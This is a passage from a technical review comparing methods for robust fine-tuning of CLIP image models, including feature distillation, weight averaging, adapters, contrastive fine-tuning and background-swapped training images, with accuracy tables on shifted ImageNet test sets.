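Lipsum-FT's results vary as much. It gained 5.6 points over vanilla fine-tuning in its own paper and 0.5 in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. The formula is the same in each case, so the difference must come from the training settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of the penalty. A single run at one penalty strength is therefore weak evidence about what a distillation method can achieve.

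### Using other images

A penalty computed on fine-tuning images controls the model directly only on those images. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, use a separate reference set, CC3M, with 3 million images and captions from the web. Their method, DiVE, fine-tunes both of CLIP's encoders with its original image-text loss. For each reference image x and its caption t, it computes how far fine-tuning has moved their vectors:

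u(x) = f(x) − f₀(x) and v(t) = g(t) − g₀(t),

where g is the text encoder. DiVE then adds two penalties, averaged over the batch:

‖u(x) − m‖² + ‖v(t) − m‖² and ‖u(x) − v(t)‖².

The vector m is a running average of all these movements. The penalties push every image and caption to move by the same amount in the same direction, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. Suppose two images have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and fine-tuning moves both by (0.1, 0.1). An L2 penalty would be 0.02 for each image before multiplying by λ. DiVE's penalty would be zero if m were also (0.1, 0.1).

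SnD distils image features on the same reference set as DiVE but allows them no shared movement. On ViT-B/16, DiVE averaged 63.2% on the five shifted sets, compared with 60.7% for SnD. On ten other datasets, zero-shot accuracy was 63.7% for DiVE, 54.4% for SnD and 66.0% for the original model.

Suzuki and colleagues attribute DiVE's advantage to the freedom to move all the vectors together. But they report that the movements were tiny, with an average length between 0.0001 and 0.001 for vectors of length 1. Unlike SnD, DiVE constrains captions as well as images, and its penalty has a different strength, so either difference could explain the advantage. They found that a stronger penalty in SnD improved its zero-shot accuracy but severely reduced its ImageNet accuracy.

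The range of reference images mattered. DiVE's average on the shifted sets was 60.6% with 8,000 images from Flickr8K, 62.3% with 118,000 from COCO and 63.2% with CC3M. Without reference images or penalties, it was 59.5%.

Yuan and colleagues instead alter the fine-tuning images. Their method, FRR-FT, makes a randomly augmented copy x̃ of each image and adds

λ₁|f(x̃) − f₀(x̃)|² + λ₂KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)),

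where f now stands for the output of the whole model. The researchers describe this as regularisation in "function space", meaning that it compares what the models compute for a range of inputs. The first term keeps the output for the altered image close to the original model's. The other term does not involve the original model at all, and asks only for similar predictions on an image and its altered copy.

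On ViT-B/32, the consistency term alone raised OOD accuracy from 45.4% to 48.5%, and both terms together raised it to 52.2%. Training on altered images can therefore add some robustness without a teacher. But Xiao and colleagues' simpler distillation on unedited images averages 52.8% on the same four shifted sets, higher than the two terms combined, although its ImageNet accuracy is lower (76.9% against 79.0%).

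The masked-image method belongs to the same family:

| Method | What it compares with the original | Images used | What can change without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | Final features | Fine-tuning images | Weights, if the final features stay the same |
| LDIFS | Features from several layers | Fine-tuning images | Weights, if all the compared features stay the same |
| CAR-FT | Probabilities of contexts | Fine-tuning images | Features that do not affect these probabilities |
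| Lipsum-FT | Similarity to random texts | Fine-tuning images | Features in directions that the texts do not cover |
| DiVE | Movement of features relative to the average | Web images and captions | A movement shared by all images and captions |
| FRR-FT | Output of the whole model | Augmented fine-tuning images | Features that do not affect the output |
| Masked-image method | Final features | Fine-tuning images with refilled patches | Weights, if the final features stay the same |

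### Measuring how far the features drift

Morelli and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look more closely at what distillation preserves. This small network rewrites a feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction often stands for one recognisable thing, such as "ladder" or "red paint", while a single number in CLIP's features rarely does.

For a feature vector r, the autoencoder computes

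s = TopK(W_e r) and r̃ = W_d s.

The matrix W_e turns the 512 features of ViT-B/16 into 2,048 activations, and TopK keeps the 16 largest and sets the rest to zero. W_d then uses these 16 numbers to rebuild the original vector as closely as possible. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the original CLIP's features for ImageNet's training images and froze it. They used four measures to compare other models with the original:

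- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall arrangement of the images in feature space. If X and Y hold the two models' features, with one row per image and each column's mean subtracted, CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖). It is 1 if the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale.
- The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) shows how badly the dictionary fits. It is Σ‖r − r̃‖² / Σ‖r − r̄‖², where r̄ is the average feature vector. A perfect fit scores 0, and using r̄ for every image would score 1.
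- Feature overlap is the average share of active dictionary features that the model has in common with the original for the same image.
- Feature entropy shows how evenly the activation is spread. A lower value means that a few dictionary features dominate.

| ViT-B/16 model | CKA | FVU | Feature overlap | Feature entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 100% | 2.63 |
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 19% | 2.67 |
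| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 0.65 | 43% | 2.66 |
| L2 penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 | 67% | 2.60 |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.25 | 78% | 2.36 |

Vanilla fine-tuning changed the features so much that the dictionary fitted them worse than a constant vector would. Morelli and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning erased about 80% of the semantic concepts, but the measurement does not establish this, because the fine-tuned model could still represent a concept such as a ladder in a direction missing from the old dictionary.

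The L2 penalty left the arrangement of images almost unchanged, yet ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 82.8%. A large gain in accuracy evidently doesn't require large changes to the features. The head can learn to use the existing features better, and small changes can move those features towards the right class.

SAE-FT, the researchers' own method, uses the dictionary during training. Let Δr be the change in an image's features and Δs the change in its dictionary activations. The penalty is

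λ₁‖Δr − W_d Δs‖² + λ₂ · (1/p) Σ (1 − mₖ)|sₖ|,

where p is the size of the dictionary, sₖ is the fine-tuned model's activation for dictionary feature k, and mₖ is 1 if that feature was active in the original model and 0 otherwise. The first term discourages changes that the dictionary cannot describe. The second discourages dictionary features that were inactive before, while leaving the model free to strengthen or weaken the active ones. In one example, the original CLIP called a pirate ship a schooner. SAE-FT strengthened the "pirate ship" feature and weakened the "schooner" feature without removing it, which corrected the answer.

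This finer control barely improved accuracy. On the four shifted sets, SAE-FT averaged 0.1 points above the L2 penalty's 64.5%. Limiting changes to 16 directions identified by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, also gave 64.5%. Halving or doubling the dictionary's size, or the number of active features, lowered SAE-FT's average by 2 to 4 points, though the researchers did not retune the penalty for each version.

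Among the methods that work, the drift measures also predict robustness poorly. WiSE-FT shares 43% of its active features with the original model, compared with 67% for the L2 penalty, but its average on the shifted sets is only 0.1 points lower. A model can therefore be robust even if it drifts further from the original than a distilled model does.

SAE-FT also worked on a newer encoder, a SigLIP 2 model of the same size. Average accuracy on the four shifted sets was 71.8% before fine-tuning, 60.5% after vanilla fine-tuning, and 73.0% after SAE-FT.

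### Can plain distillation match the masked-image method?

Xiao and colleagues did not report plain distillation for ViT-B/16, so the closest available comparison is with Morelli and colleagues' L2 penalty. Both groups started from OpenAI's CLIP and reported results on the same four shifted sets.

| Method | ImageNet (ID) | V2 | R | Sketch | A | Average of four (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
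| Masked-image method | 82.4% | 73.4% | 78.1% | 53.4% | 53.5% | 64.6% |
| L2 penalty, unedited images | 82.8% | 73.9% | 78.6% | 53.1% | 52.4% | 64.5% |

The two are nearly equal. DiVE averages 64.7% on these sets and scores 82.5% on ImageNet. Three different ways of staying close to the original CLIP therefore give almost the same result, which suggests that closeness matters more than how each method achieves it.

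The training set-ups differ, so this comparison doesn't prove that editing adds nothing. Morelli and colleagues used a third of Xiao and colleagues' learning rate and batches of 32 images instead of 512, so they trained for about 400,000 steps instead of 25,000. A lower learning rate might help plain distillation, but it might help the masked-image method just as much. With a shared training recipe on ViT-B/32, editing did add 1.6 points over the same four sets.

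The comparison also leaves out ObjectNet, which, along with ImageNet-A, is where editing helped ViT-B/32 most. On ImageNet-A, the masked-image method is still 1.1 points ahead.

Plain distillation doesn't always reach this level either. LDIFS averaged 60.5% in Yuan and colleagues' experiments with ViT-B/16, 4 points below the L2 penalty's result in Morelli and colleagues' experiments. The evidence suggests only that well-tuned distillation on ordinary images can match the masked-image method.

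A controlled test would train plain distillation and the masked-image method from the same CLIP weights, with the same code, learning rates and number of steps. It would try several penalty strengths for each method, choose among them using ID validation images, repeat each run several times, and report results on all five shifted sets. It would also need to match compute, because the masked-image method runs the student on both the original and the edited image, while plain distillation can use a single pass for both losses. If editing still improved accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A at equal ID accuracy, it would have a benefit that tuning cannot provide.

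Plain distillation adds little computational overhead. Morelli and colleagues found that the L2 penalty increased the time per training step by 1.7% and peak memory by 9% compared with vanilla fine-tuning.

### When the original model is weak

Distillation assumes that the original model's features are worth keeping. This is doubtful for camera-trap and satellite images, on which zero-shot CLIP does badly. Morelli and colleagues report these OOD scores for ViT-B/16:

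| Test | Zero-shot | Vanilla fine-tuning | L2 penalty | SAE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 11.0 | 35.6 | 34.7 | 38.1 |
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region | 18.7 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 42.8 |

On iWildCam, the L2 penalty scored 0.9 lower than vanilla fine-tuning. This difference is within the variation between training runs, since SAE-FT's score had a standard deviation of 1.6, but there is no sign of the large benefit seen on ImageNet. Morelli and colleagues argue that a weak original model has to change more, and that SAE-FT allows this because it can reweight existing features.

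FMoW is harder to explain this way. Zero-shot accuracy is low there too, yet the L2 penalty raised the OOD score by 2.6 points. A low zero-shot score can mean that the features are poor, but it can also mean that they don't match the class names well, in which case a new head can still use them well. Linear-probe accuracy would be a better guide than zero-shot accuracy to whether the features are worth preserving.

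In Yuan and colleagues' much more favourable results, most of LDIFS's apparent gain on iWildCam probably comes from a weak vanilla baseline. LDIFS raised the OOD macro F1 of ViT-B/16 from 22.3 to 34.4, which is still slightly lower than the vanilla baselines of 35.6 in Morelli and colleagues' table and 35.0 in Suzuki and colleagues' measurements.

Distillation can also preserve faults in a model that is accurate overall, such as CLIP's reliance on backgrounds.

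### Copying attention instead of features

Distillation can also target the original model's attention maps, which do not record what the features contain. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) tested whether copying these maps also transfers robustness. The teacher was a small vision transformer pre-trained without labels on 100 ImageNet classes. One group of student models started from the teacher's weights and was fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Another started from random weights and was trained both to predict class labels and to match the teacher's attention in every layer.

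The students that copied the teacher's attention matched it almost perfectly on new images, with an average KL divergence of 0.017, compared with 1.65 for the fine-tuned students. Yet the copying students were less robust when ID accuracy determined when training stopped. Ponnock measured robustness as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and the copying students trailed by 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points in three pairs of runs.

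Training them for the full 300 passes through the data reduced these gaps to 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1 points, while their attention hardly changed. Whatever improved during the extra training, it was not the attention pattern. (The choice of measure matters here. Under the regression-based definition of effective robustness, robustness fell with longer training.)

To test whether attention causes the difference in robustness, Ponnock then added a penalty that made the patches attend to less similar places. The strongest penalty reduced this similarity by about half the difference between the copying and fine-tuned students. Ponnock had predicted that this would narrow the robustness gap, but found no detectable effect. Across four penalty strengths, average robustness at matched ID accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.8 points, with no trend.

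Each strength had only three runs, and the 95% intervals extended at least 2.6 points either way, so a moderate effect remains possible. The penalty also moved attention in only one direction, away from the pattern in the fine-tuned students.

The results support distilling features rather than attention, but only by elimination, because Ponnock did not measure which features mattered. The experiments also used a much smaller model and dataset than CLIP's, and a teacher that was not trained on text.

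## How do weight averaging and other fine-tuning recipes compare?

WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original CLIP and a vanilla fine-tuned model after training. Its accuracy is close to that of the masked-image method, and it requires almost no compute beyond vanilla fine-tuning. R-Adapter, which trains small added layers and then applies the same kind of averaging, has higher OOD accuracy than either.

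### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues combine each original weight θ₀ with the corresponding fine-tuned weight θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

Setting α to 0 gives the zero-shot model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 for users who know nothing about the images the model will be used on.

If fine-tuning changes only the head, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores. This works well when each model is more confident on the images it handles better. Suppose that, for a sketch of a lemon, the zero-shot model scores "lemon" 3 points above "orange" and the fine-tuned model scores it 1 point below. The average still puts "lemon" 1 point ahead. Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern for heads trained on a frozen CLIP. The zero-shot model was more confident on shifted images,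 and the trained head was more confident on ImageNet.

In a network with several layers, averaging the weights is different from averaging the scores, and it usually fails. For example, two small networks with two hidden units each can both compute x₁ − x₂ using different weights. In one, the first unit copies x₁, the second copies x₂, and the output is the first unit minus the second. In the other, the first unit copies x₂, the second copies x₁, and the output is the second unit minus the first. If we average their weights, each unit computes (x₁ + x₂)/2 and both output weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input. Averaging two large networks trained from separate random starts similarly gives a model no better than an untrained one.

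Networks that share part of their training can avoid this, probably because their units keep similar roles. Earlier work by Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned the same pre-trained network twice and found that error stayed low all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Wortsman and colleagues found something similar between the zero-shot CLIP and its fine-tuned version. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, the averaged model satisfied

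Acc(θ) ≥ (1 − α)Acc(θ₀) + αAcc(θ₁)

for every α, so its accuracy never dipped below a straight line between the two models' accuracies. Why the path has this shape is still an open problem.

For the largest CLIP model, ViT-L/14, averaging with α = 0.5 raised ImageNet accuracy from 86.2% to 86.8% and the OOD average from 68.6% to 76.9%, which is also 3.5 points above the zero-shot model's average. On six other datasets, ID accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.8 points. OOD scores rose by 3.5 points on FMoW's satellite images and 6.2 points on iWildCam's camera-trap pictures, although the zero-shot model scored below 30% on both.

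Averaging also makes the choice of learning rate less important. In experiments with ViT-B/16, Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and other settings, and none of these changes beat the best trade-offs from averaging. Only a running average of the weights during training matched those trade-offs.

*The Geometry of Robustness*, a later paper, reported less favourable results for WiSE-FT. On ViT-B/32, WiSE-FT scored 70.2% on ImageNet, compared with 74.9% for vanilla fine-tuning. Its average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A was 50.2%, barely above the zero-shot model's 49.9%. The paper may have used a different mixing coefficient, α. Averaging moves the weights α times as far from the original as fine-tuning did, and the paper gives relative distances of 0.08 for WiSE-FT and 0.38 for vanilla fine-tuning. If both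 figures come from the same fine-tuned model, α was about 0.2, which would explain the low ImageNet accuracy.

### Averaging many models, or mixing per image

A model soup is an average of several fine-tuned models that started from the same pre-trained weights. The best-known version for ViT-B/32, a "uniform soup", gives equal weight to models trained with different settings, some with strong data augmentation. It scores 80.0% on ImageNet and averages 51.6% on the five shifted sets. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* lists 72 times as many trained weights for the soup as for a single model, so it apparently required 72 fine-tuning runs.

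A single α may not suit both ID and OOD images. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, mixed the predictions of a zero-shot and a fine-tuned ViT-B/16. ImageNet accuracy was highest at α = 0.5 and OOD accuracy at α = 0.3. Using 0.3 cost 3.6 points on ImageNet, and using 0.5 cost 1.6 points on the shifted sets. (A figure caption in the paper swaps these two losses, but the main results fit this version.)

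They therefore choose a separate mix for each image, as follows:

1. Collect the training images that the fine-tuned model classifies correctly and the zero-shot model gets wrong, and store their features.
2. For a new image x, measure the distance d(x) from its features to this collection. To limit the effect of mislabelled images, use the k-th nearest member instead of the nearest, with k equal to 0.1% of the collection.
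3. Give the fine-tuned model's prediction the weight ω(x) = σ(−(d(x) − a)/b), and give the zero-shot model's prediction the rest.

Here σ is the inverse of the logit, as in the formula for effective robustness. For ViT-B/32, Zhu and colleagues set a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, choosing both by ID validation accuracy. The fine-tuned model then gets a weight of 0.84 for an image at a distance of 0.5 and 0.46 for one at 1.6. The closest test images mostly showed species that are hard to tell apart, such as newts, and the furthest included tattoos, cartoons and sketches.

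On ViT-B/16, per-image mixing scored 82.3% on ImageNet and averaged 61.8% on the shifted sets. Zhu and colleagues compare this with weight averaging, which gave 82.5% and 60.6% with α chosen for the best ID validation accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues, who published the fine-tuned weights that Zhu and colleagues used, report 81.7% and 63.0% for weight averaging (WiSE-FT) at the default α = 0.5. Compared with that default, per-image mixing gains 0.6 points on ImageNet and loses 1.2 on the shifted sets, so it hasn't clearly removed the trade-off. Starting from an LP-FT model instead of a vanilla one raises per-image mixing's average on the shifted sets to 62.4%.

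### Comparison with the masked-image method

Xiao and colleagues compare their method with WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 and with the uniform soup:

| Model | Method | ImageNet (ID) | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | WiSE-FT | 76.6% | 66.6% | 70.2% | 47.1% | 46.3% | 31.9% | 52.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | Uniform soup | 80.0% | 68.6% | 66.6% | 47.7% | 46.1% | 29.2% | 51.6% |
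| ViT-B/32 | Masked images | 77.5% | 67.1% | 69.7% | 46.9% | 48.0% | 33.8% | 53.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 53.9% | 57.3% | 52.2% | 63.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Masked images | 82.4% | 73.4% | 78.1% | 53.4% | 57.9% | 53.5% | 63.3% |

The masked-image method beats WiSE-FT on ImageNet and on the OOD average for both models, but its OOD lead shrinks from 0.7 points on ViT-B/32 to 0.3 on ViT-B/16. On ViT-B/16, as on ViT-B/32, WiSE-FT leads on renditions and sketches, while the masked-image method leads on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The soup gains most on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 and does worst of the three on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. One might expect this, since the soup averages only fine-tuned models and excludes the original CLIP.

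The ViT-B/16 comparison is less controlled than the ViT-B/32 one because Xiao and colleagues ran WiSE-FT themselves on ViT-B/32 but copied the published figures for ViT-B/16. The published figures came from a fine-tuned model that had scored 1.0 point higher on the OOD average than their own vanilla baseline, which could explain some of the smaller lead.

### Why the two methods don't combine

Since the two methods do well on different test sets, Xiao and colleagues tried to combine them by averaging the weights of the masked-image model and the zero-shot model. With a vanilla fine-tuned model, α = 0.5 usually improves both ID and OOD accuracy. With the masked-image model, OOD accuracy rose only when α was close to 1, and ImageNet accuracy fell even then.

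Xiao and colleagues suggest that their training may move the weights out of the low-error region, or "basin", that the pre-trained model shares with most vanilla fine-tuned models. A straight line from the new weights to the pre-trained ones would then cross a region of high error. They did not test this directly.

Another explanation is that the masked-image model has already kept most of what averaging would restore. Distillation keeps its features close to those of the original model, so the two models may make many of the same mistakes. Averaging their weights would then mainly move the better model towards the weaker one.

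Measuring accuracy along the path would help separate these explanations. On ViT-B/32, the zero-shot and masked-image models score 63.4% and 77.5% on ImageNet, so the straight-line value at α = 0.5 is about 70.5%. A much lower score there would reveal a barrier between the two models, as the first explanation predicts. A score at or above 70.5% would favour the second explanation, especially if the masked-image model also shared more errors with the zero-shot model than the vanilla model does.

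Abdollahpourrostam, Sanyal and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Unveiling CLIP Dynamics*, found that averaging improved OOD accuracy more when there was no barrier between the zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP models. This makes the basin explanation plausible but doesn't show that a barrier separates the masked-image model from the zero-shot one.

Some other training penalties do add to the benefit of averaging. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a penalty that favours simpler functions during fine-tuning. Averaging the resulting models with zero-shot CLIP gave a better trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy than averaging models fine-tuned without the penalty, across the full range of the mixing weight α.

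Xiao and colleagues had slightly more success using WiSE-FT as a second teacher, which raised both accuracies a little. The added loss term pulls the model's class probabilities towards those of the WiSE-FT model. Adding the same teacher to vanilla fine-tuning helped much more, but accuracy was still lower than with the masked-image method alone, especially on OOD images.

### Fine-tuning with the pre-training loss

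FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain", is a 2023 method by Goyal and colleagues that replaces the cross-entropy loss on class scores with CLIP's original image-text loss. It turns each label into a sentence, such as "a photo of a lemon", and trains both encoders to match images with their sentences. If fᵢ and gᵢ are the vectors for image i and its sentence, scaled to length one, the image half of the loss is

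−Σᵢ ln[exp(fᵢ · gᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(fᵢ · gⱼ / τ)],

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates close matches. The other half matches each sentence with the images in the same way. Once training ends, the text encoder supplies the class vectors, as in zero-shot classification.

The loss treats only one sentence in the batch as correct for each image. If a batch contains two images of lemons, the loss pushes each image away from the other's sentence, although both sentences are right. In a random batch of 512 images from 1,000 equally common classes, about 40% of the images would share a class with at least one other. FLYP does not correct for this overlap, and neither does *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a later paper on adversarial robustness, when it runs FLYP as a baseline.

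On ViT-B/16, FLYP scores 82.6% on ImageNet and averages 60.2% on the shifted sets. Averaging its weights with the original CLIP's raises these to 82.9% and 63.1%, close to the masked-image method's 82.4% and 63.3%. Averaging therefore still helps a model fine-tuned with the pre-training loss. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, FLYP also reduced accuracy on unrelated tasks. On eight other datasets, including cars, textures and satellite images, average zero-shot accuracy was 59.3% for the original ViT-B/32, 57.2% after vanilla fine-tuning, 54.4% after FLYP and 60.4% with WiSE-FT.

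*Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Kang and Ryu, 2026) corrects the problem of repeated classes by counting every sentence of the right class as a match and adding a term that rewards the model when the matches outweigh the mismatches. It also pairs each training image with an altered copy whose sentence names the alteration.

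Counting all matches as correct made the largest difference. On ViT-B/32, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 78.4% and the OOD average from 46.4% to 51.0%. The gain was probably this large because every image appears twice in this set-up, so a loss that allows only one correct sentence per image always counts at least one good match as wrong. Naming the alteration in the sentence added only 0.8 points on ImageNet and 0.7 on the OOD average over a plain sentence.

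The full method reaches 83.3% on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, the highest ID accuracy among the ViT-B/16 results compared here. Oh and colleagues also report an OOD score 0.9 points above the previous best in their comparison, which leaves out both the masked-image method and R-Adapter. With ViT-B/32, the method scores 79.4% on ImageNet, 1.9 points above the masked-image method, and averages 51.4% on the shifted sets, 1.7 points below it.

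### Training small added layers

R-Adapter, the method in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models*, freezes CLIP and adds a small trainable layer, or adapter, after each attention block and each feed-forward block in both encoders. An adapter with weight matrix A turns its input X into X + XA. Because it contains no non-linear step, it can merge with the frozen layer W before it:

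XW + XWA = XW(I + A),

where I is the identity matrix. After merging, the model has the same size and speed as the original.

The same algebra makes weight averaging simple. Multiplying A by α before merging gives

W(I + αA) = (1 − α)W + αW(I + A),

which is a WiSE-FT average of the original and adapted layers. If W were the single number 2 and A were 0.5, the adapted weight would be 3. With α = 0.5 the merged weight is 2.5, halfway between the two.

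R-Adapter also switches off random adapters during training, keeps a running average of their weights, and uses a loss that allows several correct sentences per image. But the rescaling by α accounts for most of its gain in robustness. On ViT-B/32, the basic adapter averaged 47.7% on the shifted sets, below the zero-shot model's 48.7%, so training few weights is evidently not enough to keep a model robust. Adding only the rescaling raised the average to 53.5%, and the full method reached 54.3%.

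The paper compares R-Adapter directly with the masked-image method:

| Model | Method | ImageNet (ID) | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Masked images | 77.5% | 69.7% | 46.9% | 48.0% | 33.8% | 53.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | R-Adapter | 77.7% | 70.8% | 47.8% | 49.7% | 35.6% | 54.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | Masked images | 82.4% | 78.1% | 53.4% | 57.9% | 53.5% | 63.3% |
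| ViT-B/16 | R-Adapter | 82.0% | 79.1% | 53.9% | 59.7% | 57.5% | 64.8% |

R-Adapter leads on every shifted set shown, and its largest lead on ViT-B/16 is 4.0 points, on ImageNet-A. Editing the images had helped Xiao and colleagues most on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but R-Adapter uses no edited images, so counterfactual images are not necessary for good accuracy on objects in unusual settings. They could still improve R-Adapter, since it also differs from Xiao and colleagues' method in its loss, its learning rate and whether it adapts the text encoder.

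Newer methods have not clearly overtaken R-Adapter on OOD accuracy. Its ViT-B/16 model averages 66.0% on the four shifted sets other than ObjectNet, compared with 64.6% for SAE-FT, the 2026 method of Morelli and colleagues. SAE-FT is 0.9 points ahead on ImageNet.

### Training and inference costs

The methods differ more in cost than in accuracy:

| Method | Training | Classifying a new image |
|---|---|---|
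| WiSE-FT | One vanilla run, then an average | One model |
| Uniform soup | Apparently 72 vanilla runs | One model |
| Per-image mixing | One vanilla run, plus stored features | Two models and a search |
| Masked images | Extra passes through the encoder at every step | One model |
| FLYP | Both encoders (149.6 million weights for ViT-B/16) | One model |
| R-Adapter | Adapters in both encoders (20.5 million weights) | One model |
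| Oh and colleagues' method | Up to 1.7 times FLYP's time per step | One model |

By a rough estimate, the masked-image method needs three times as much compute per training step as vanilla fine-tuning. Suppose a forward pass through the encoder takes 1 unit of compute and a full backward pass takes 2, so a vanilla step takes 3. The masked-image method uses 3 units for the ordinary image, 3 for the edited one, 1 for the teacher's forward pass, and about 2 for the activation map, for a total of about 9. Random masks need no map and would reduce the total to 7. Actual training times would also depend on memory and on how well the code reuses earlier passes.

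R-Adapter trains less than a quarter as many weights as vanilla fine-tuning of ViT-B/16, but it reduces computation by less, because each step still runs both encoders and sends gradients back through their frozen layers. The clearer savings are in memory, because the optimiser tracks fewer weights, and in storage, because a user with several tasks can keep one copy of CLIP and a separate small set of adapters for each task.

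WiSE-FT is the easiest method to add to an existing project. Anyone with the original CLIP and a fine-tuned copy can average their weights and test several values of α without further training. Per-image mixing also needs no further training, but it doubles the computation needed to run the model on each image, and its search adds about 1.8 milliseconds.

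## Do better counterfactual images, or direct control of what the model looks at, help more?

When the misleading cue is a known background, training on images with swapped backgrounds helps a lot, even if the images look crude. Training ImageNet classifiers so that their relevance maps fall on the object has raised their accuracy by 6 to 8 points on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. None of the studies below compares the two approaches on a fine-tuned CLIP model. Only one method here has results for fine-tuned CLIP on the usual shifted test sets. It uses text to specify spurious features, and it does about as well as a plain penalty on feature changes.

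### Edited images that keep their label

The masked-image method gives its composites no label because the mask may have removed the object. If someone has marked where the object is, an image can keep its label when the background changes. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) uses such annotations to make two edited versions of each training image. The "factual" version keeps the object and replaces the background. The "counterfactual" version keeps the background and fills the hole where the object was.

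They add two losses to the usual cross-entropy on the original image. One rewards a high probability for the correct class on the factual version, and the other rewards a low one on the counterfactual version. In the earlier butterfly example, the model that used the background gave a flower alone a score of 3, which is a 95% probability of "red admiral". The counterfactual loss penalises that answer directly, whereas the masked-image method corrects it only if the original CLIP gives a different answer.

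AutoBackSwap, the method of Roder and Schweighofer, needs object labels for only a few hundred images and no extra losses. It works as follows:

1. Divide each of these images into a 16-by-16 grid and mark the squares that show the object. For Waterbirds, one person labelled 287 images in a little over four hours.
2. Train a small network, the detector, to predict these marks, and run it on the whole training set.
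3. Cut out each object with a strict threshold, so that little background comes with it. Remove the object from the background with a looser threshold, so that no part of it stays behind.
4. Fill the hole in each background with AOT-GAN, a network that completes missing parts of pictures.
5. At each training step, rotate, resize and shift a random object, and paste it onto a random background. To choose the background, pick a class at random and then one of that class's images.
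6. Train the classifier on these composites with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, using the object's label.

A landbird now appears equally often on backgrounds from landbird pictures and from waterbird pictures, so the background no longer predicts the label.

Roder and Schweighofer tested this on Waterbirds with and without the 240 training images in which bird and background do not match. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

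| Training method | ResNet-50, all training images | ResNet-50, matching images only | Vision transformer, matching images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 74.9% | 33.4% | 21.4% |
| Vanilla with CutMix and other strong augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% | 20.9% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% | 45.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% | 89.8% |

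Retraining the last layer works only if some images break the correlation. AutoBackSwap creates such images, so it loses less than 1 point on the ResNet-50 when the real ones are missing.

Without those images, AutoBackSwap beats Chang and colleagues' method by 13.1 points on the ResNet-50, although the older method was given exact outlines of every bird. One possible reason is that the older method still trains on the original images, in which the background predicts the label perfectly. Another is that Waterbirds has only two classes, so lowering the probability of "landbird" on an empty landscape raises that of "waterbird", which could teach the model the reverse association. On the vision transformer, part of the gap may come from the settings, which Roder and Schweighofer carried over from the ResNet-50 by a general rule instead of retuning them.

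AutoBackSwap's lead nearly disappears on other datasets. Across the six tests with generated pictures of dogs, its worst-group accuracy averages 79.6%, compared with 78.8% for Chang and colleagues' older method and 63.1% for vanilla fine-tuning. On generated pictures of vehicles, AutoBackSwap scores 87.2%, Chang and colleagues' method 87.5% and vanilla fine-tuning only 9.5%. Both methods therefore do well when a background cue is strong, but it is less clear which is better.

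### How good do the edits have to be?

Realistic infilling matters little for AutoBackSwap. When Roder and Schweighofer filled the holes with scrambled pixels or the image's average colour instead of using AOT-GAN, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by only about 2 points. The pasted birds also often stand in implausible places, without obvious harm to accuracy.

Covering the whole object matters more than excluding all of the background. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers marked only squares that lay entirely within the bird, but hardly at all when they marked every square containing any part of it. Class activation maps tend to miss part of the object, which is the more harmful error. At a threshold of 0.5, Xiao and colleagues' masks covered only a third of the animal, so a version of AutoBackSwap that used such maps would probably need a much lower threshold.

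These tests mainly used a ResNet-50 and one known background cue. The researchers tuned the settings partly by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires knowing the groups. They warn that background swapping does not address cues within the object or a bias towards texture. On the dog pictures, a zero-shot CLIP model much larger than a ResNet-50 averaged 84.8%, better than either editing method. The results don't show whether background swapping would help a fine-tuned CLIP on sketches or artworks.

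### Counterfactuals from a generative model

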